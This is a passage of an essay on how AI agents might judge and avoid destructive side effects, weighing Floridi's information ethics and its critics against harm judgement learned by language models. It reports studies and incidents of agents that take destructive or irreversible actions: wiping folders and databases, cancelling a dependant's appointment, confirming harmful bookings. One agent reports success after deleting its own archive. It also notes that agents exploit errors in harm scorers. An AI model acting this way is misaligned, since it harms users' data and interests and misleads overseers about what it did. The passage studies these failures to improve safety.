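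The method could therefore give sensible results for most of the seven test changes. Nobody has worked to keep a shuffled deck or the air in a particular arrangement, so rearranging them does not count as a loss. The text of a novel would almost never appear on a disk unless someone wanted it there, so both ways of overwriting it do count as a loss. The other results depend on which features the agent uses. An agent with a feature for "readable by its owner" would object to losing the encryption key, and one with a feature for "this particular text" would object to replacing the novel.

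A taped lid and a handwritten date on the bucket would suggest that someone wants to keep the water. Water kept as a keepsake in an open bucket by the pool looks like any other water. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, a 2020 paper, treats the initial state as an implicit human choice, alongside deliberate feedback such as rewarding or punishing a robot. But a widow who hasn't yet had time to put the bucket somewhere safe has not chosen to leave it by the pool.

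### Structure as something good in itself

The philosopher Luciano Floridi takes the opposite view, that destroying informational structure is bad even if nobody wants it. In *On the Intrinsic Value of Information Objects and the Infosphere*, he argues that everything that exists is an information object, a bundle of properties together with rules for how it behaves. A chess pawn is one, so a cork can replace a lost pawn. He holds that every such object deserves at least minimal respect, which stronger moral considerations can override. His theory, information ethics, includes laws against causing "entropy" and in favour of preventing it, removing it and enriching the whole informational environment.

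Floridi uses "entropy" to mean the destruction or corruption of information objects, and he stresses that this is not the entropy of physics. He argues by gradually widening the range of things that deserve respect. Most people think that human beings deserve respect even if they have lost their reason, and that a corpse deserves some too. Many would extend respect to animals, plants and the giant Buddha statues of Bamiyan. Floridi sees no good reason not to extend it to everything that exists. He answers the objection that this asks too much by saying that respect for most objects is easy to override, and that fallible people should err on the side of including too much.

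If Floridi is right, an agent might have a reason to preserve structure without consulting anyone's preferences, but he doesn't provide a way to measure the loss without relying on values. *Information Ethics, its Nature and Scope* explains that any description of an object depends on a "level of abstraction", the set of properties an observer picks out. A collector, a home mechanic and an economist can each describe different properties of the same vehicle, according to their interests. Kicking over a bucket destroys almost nothing if its contents are described as "ten litres of water", but everything if they are described as "my husband's bathwater". The formal version of the theory also relies on human judgement, because *Artificial evil and the foundation of computer ethics* defines an "entropy structure" that "encapsulates human value judgement".

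Brey (2008), in *Do We Have Moral Duties Towards Information Objects?*, agrees that some lifeless things deserve respect but denies that this makes them valuable in themselves. People respect one another's property, for instance, for the owner's sake. He also argues that Floridi's theory ranks all information objects equally, so that a human being is worth no more than a vat of toxic waste and Shakespeare no more than pulp fiction. Floridi can reply that people have other kinds of value, but those come from outside the theory. Brey also objects that things differ only relative to someone's criteria. Ethanol and methanol are different chemicals by one criterion and both alcohols by another.

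Himma (2004), in *There's something about Mary*, also finds Floridi's arguments insufficient and his conclusion intuitively implausible. Doyle (2010), in *A critique of information ethics*, argues that Floridi gives no adequate reason to extend moral concern beyond beings that can suffer or have preferences, and that the theory's practical implications are mostly unclear. The lack of a ranking of objects is the most serious problem for an impact-averse agent, because almost every action destroys some objects to protect or create others.

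### Judgement learned from people

Language models are another source of information about human preferences, because they are trained on human writing. A model given a description of the widow's bucket can recognise it as a keepsake without a formula. Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that such models can often identify harmful actions but don't reliably apply that information when they act.

*LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested separately whether agents know that a kind of action is risky, notice the risk in a record of an agent's actions, and avoid the action themselves. Agents often agreed that a command to delete everything on a computer is dangerous, but were likely to overlook such risks in a record or even take the risky action. A separate verifier, which worked from a more abstract description of what the agent was about to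 do, reduced risky actions by 55.3%.

*SEAM*, a study from November 2026, found a similar gap in agents that make bookings through ordinary web pages. In its harmful cases, a recorded fact about a person should stop the booking. Agents recognised the harm when they were shown the same pages from the task and asked whether anything should prevent confirmation, but they still confirmed the booking during the task itself. When they acted without first reasoning in writing, they never mentioned the decisive fact in 98.8% of the harmful runs. With written reasoning, they often stated the conflict and confirmed anyway.

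A single instruction can also change an agent's caution in unrelated cases. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user tells an agent to delete a scheduled job without asking for confirmation, and the agent saves a general note not to ask before destructive actions. Later it has to cancel what looks like a duplicate appointment. Without the note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked the records and found that the second booking was a dependant's last chance to enrol before a deadline. It acted unsafely in none of ten runs, whereas with the note it cancelled the appointment in all ten.

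Some agents don't pause even when an instruction looks like a mistake. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a request that began with archiving one file and ended with deleting everything in the documents folder. Gemini 3 Flash deleted it all, including the archive it had just made, and reported success. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that irreversible steps like this make an agent's mistakes worse than a chatbot's, because an early one limits every later attempt at correction.

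Training helps models avoid destructive actions. OpenAI found that its Codex coding models were more likely to attempt such actions when they came across edits a user had made while the models were working. It trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving them in place. Over successive models, the rate of avoiding destructive actions rose from 66% to 76% and then 88%. In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the result but noted the remaining 12%.

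*The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) collected users' reports that a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had wiped most of the files on a Mac and destroyed a production database. In every reported case, the user had given the agent full access without a sandbox to limit which files it could change. These anecdotes don't show how often such losses happen.

Better questions can bring out more of what a model knows. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) argues that a wrong action often passes every check meant to confirm that it is right. Before each action that would change something, their agent predicts the intended effect, lists specific ways the action could be wrong, and checks for them by observing the environment without changing it. It acts only if no objection remains. This worked better than stronger baselines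 that used written reasoning and worked examples, and Oh and colleagues conclude that agents have an underused ability to recognise their own mistakes.

A designer could measure deviation by having a language model score how bad each difference from the baseline is. The agent would then tend to choose actions whose harm the model underestimates, as it would with any imperfect estimate. The model also needs the relevant facts. If nothing beside the pool shows whose bathwater is in the bucket, even a model that predicts grief accurately would need someone to tell it.
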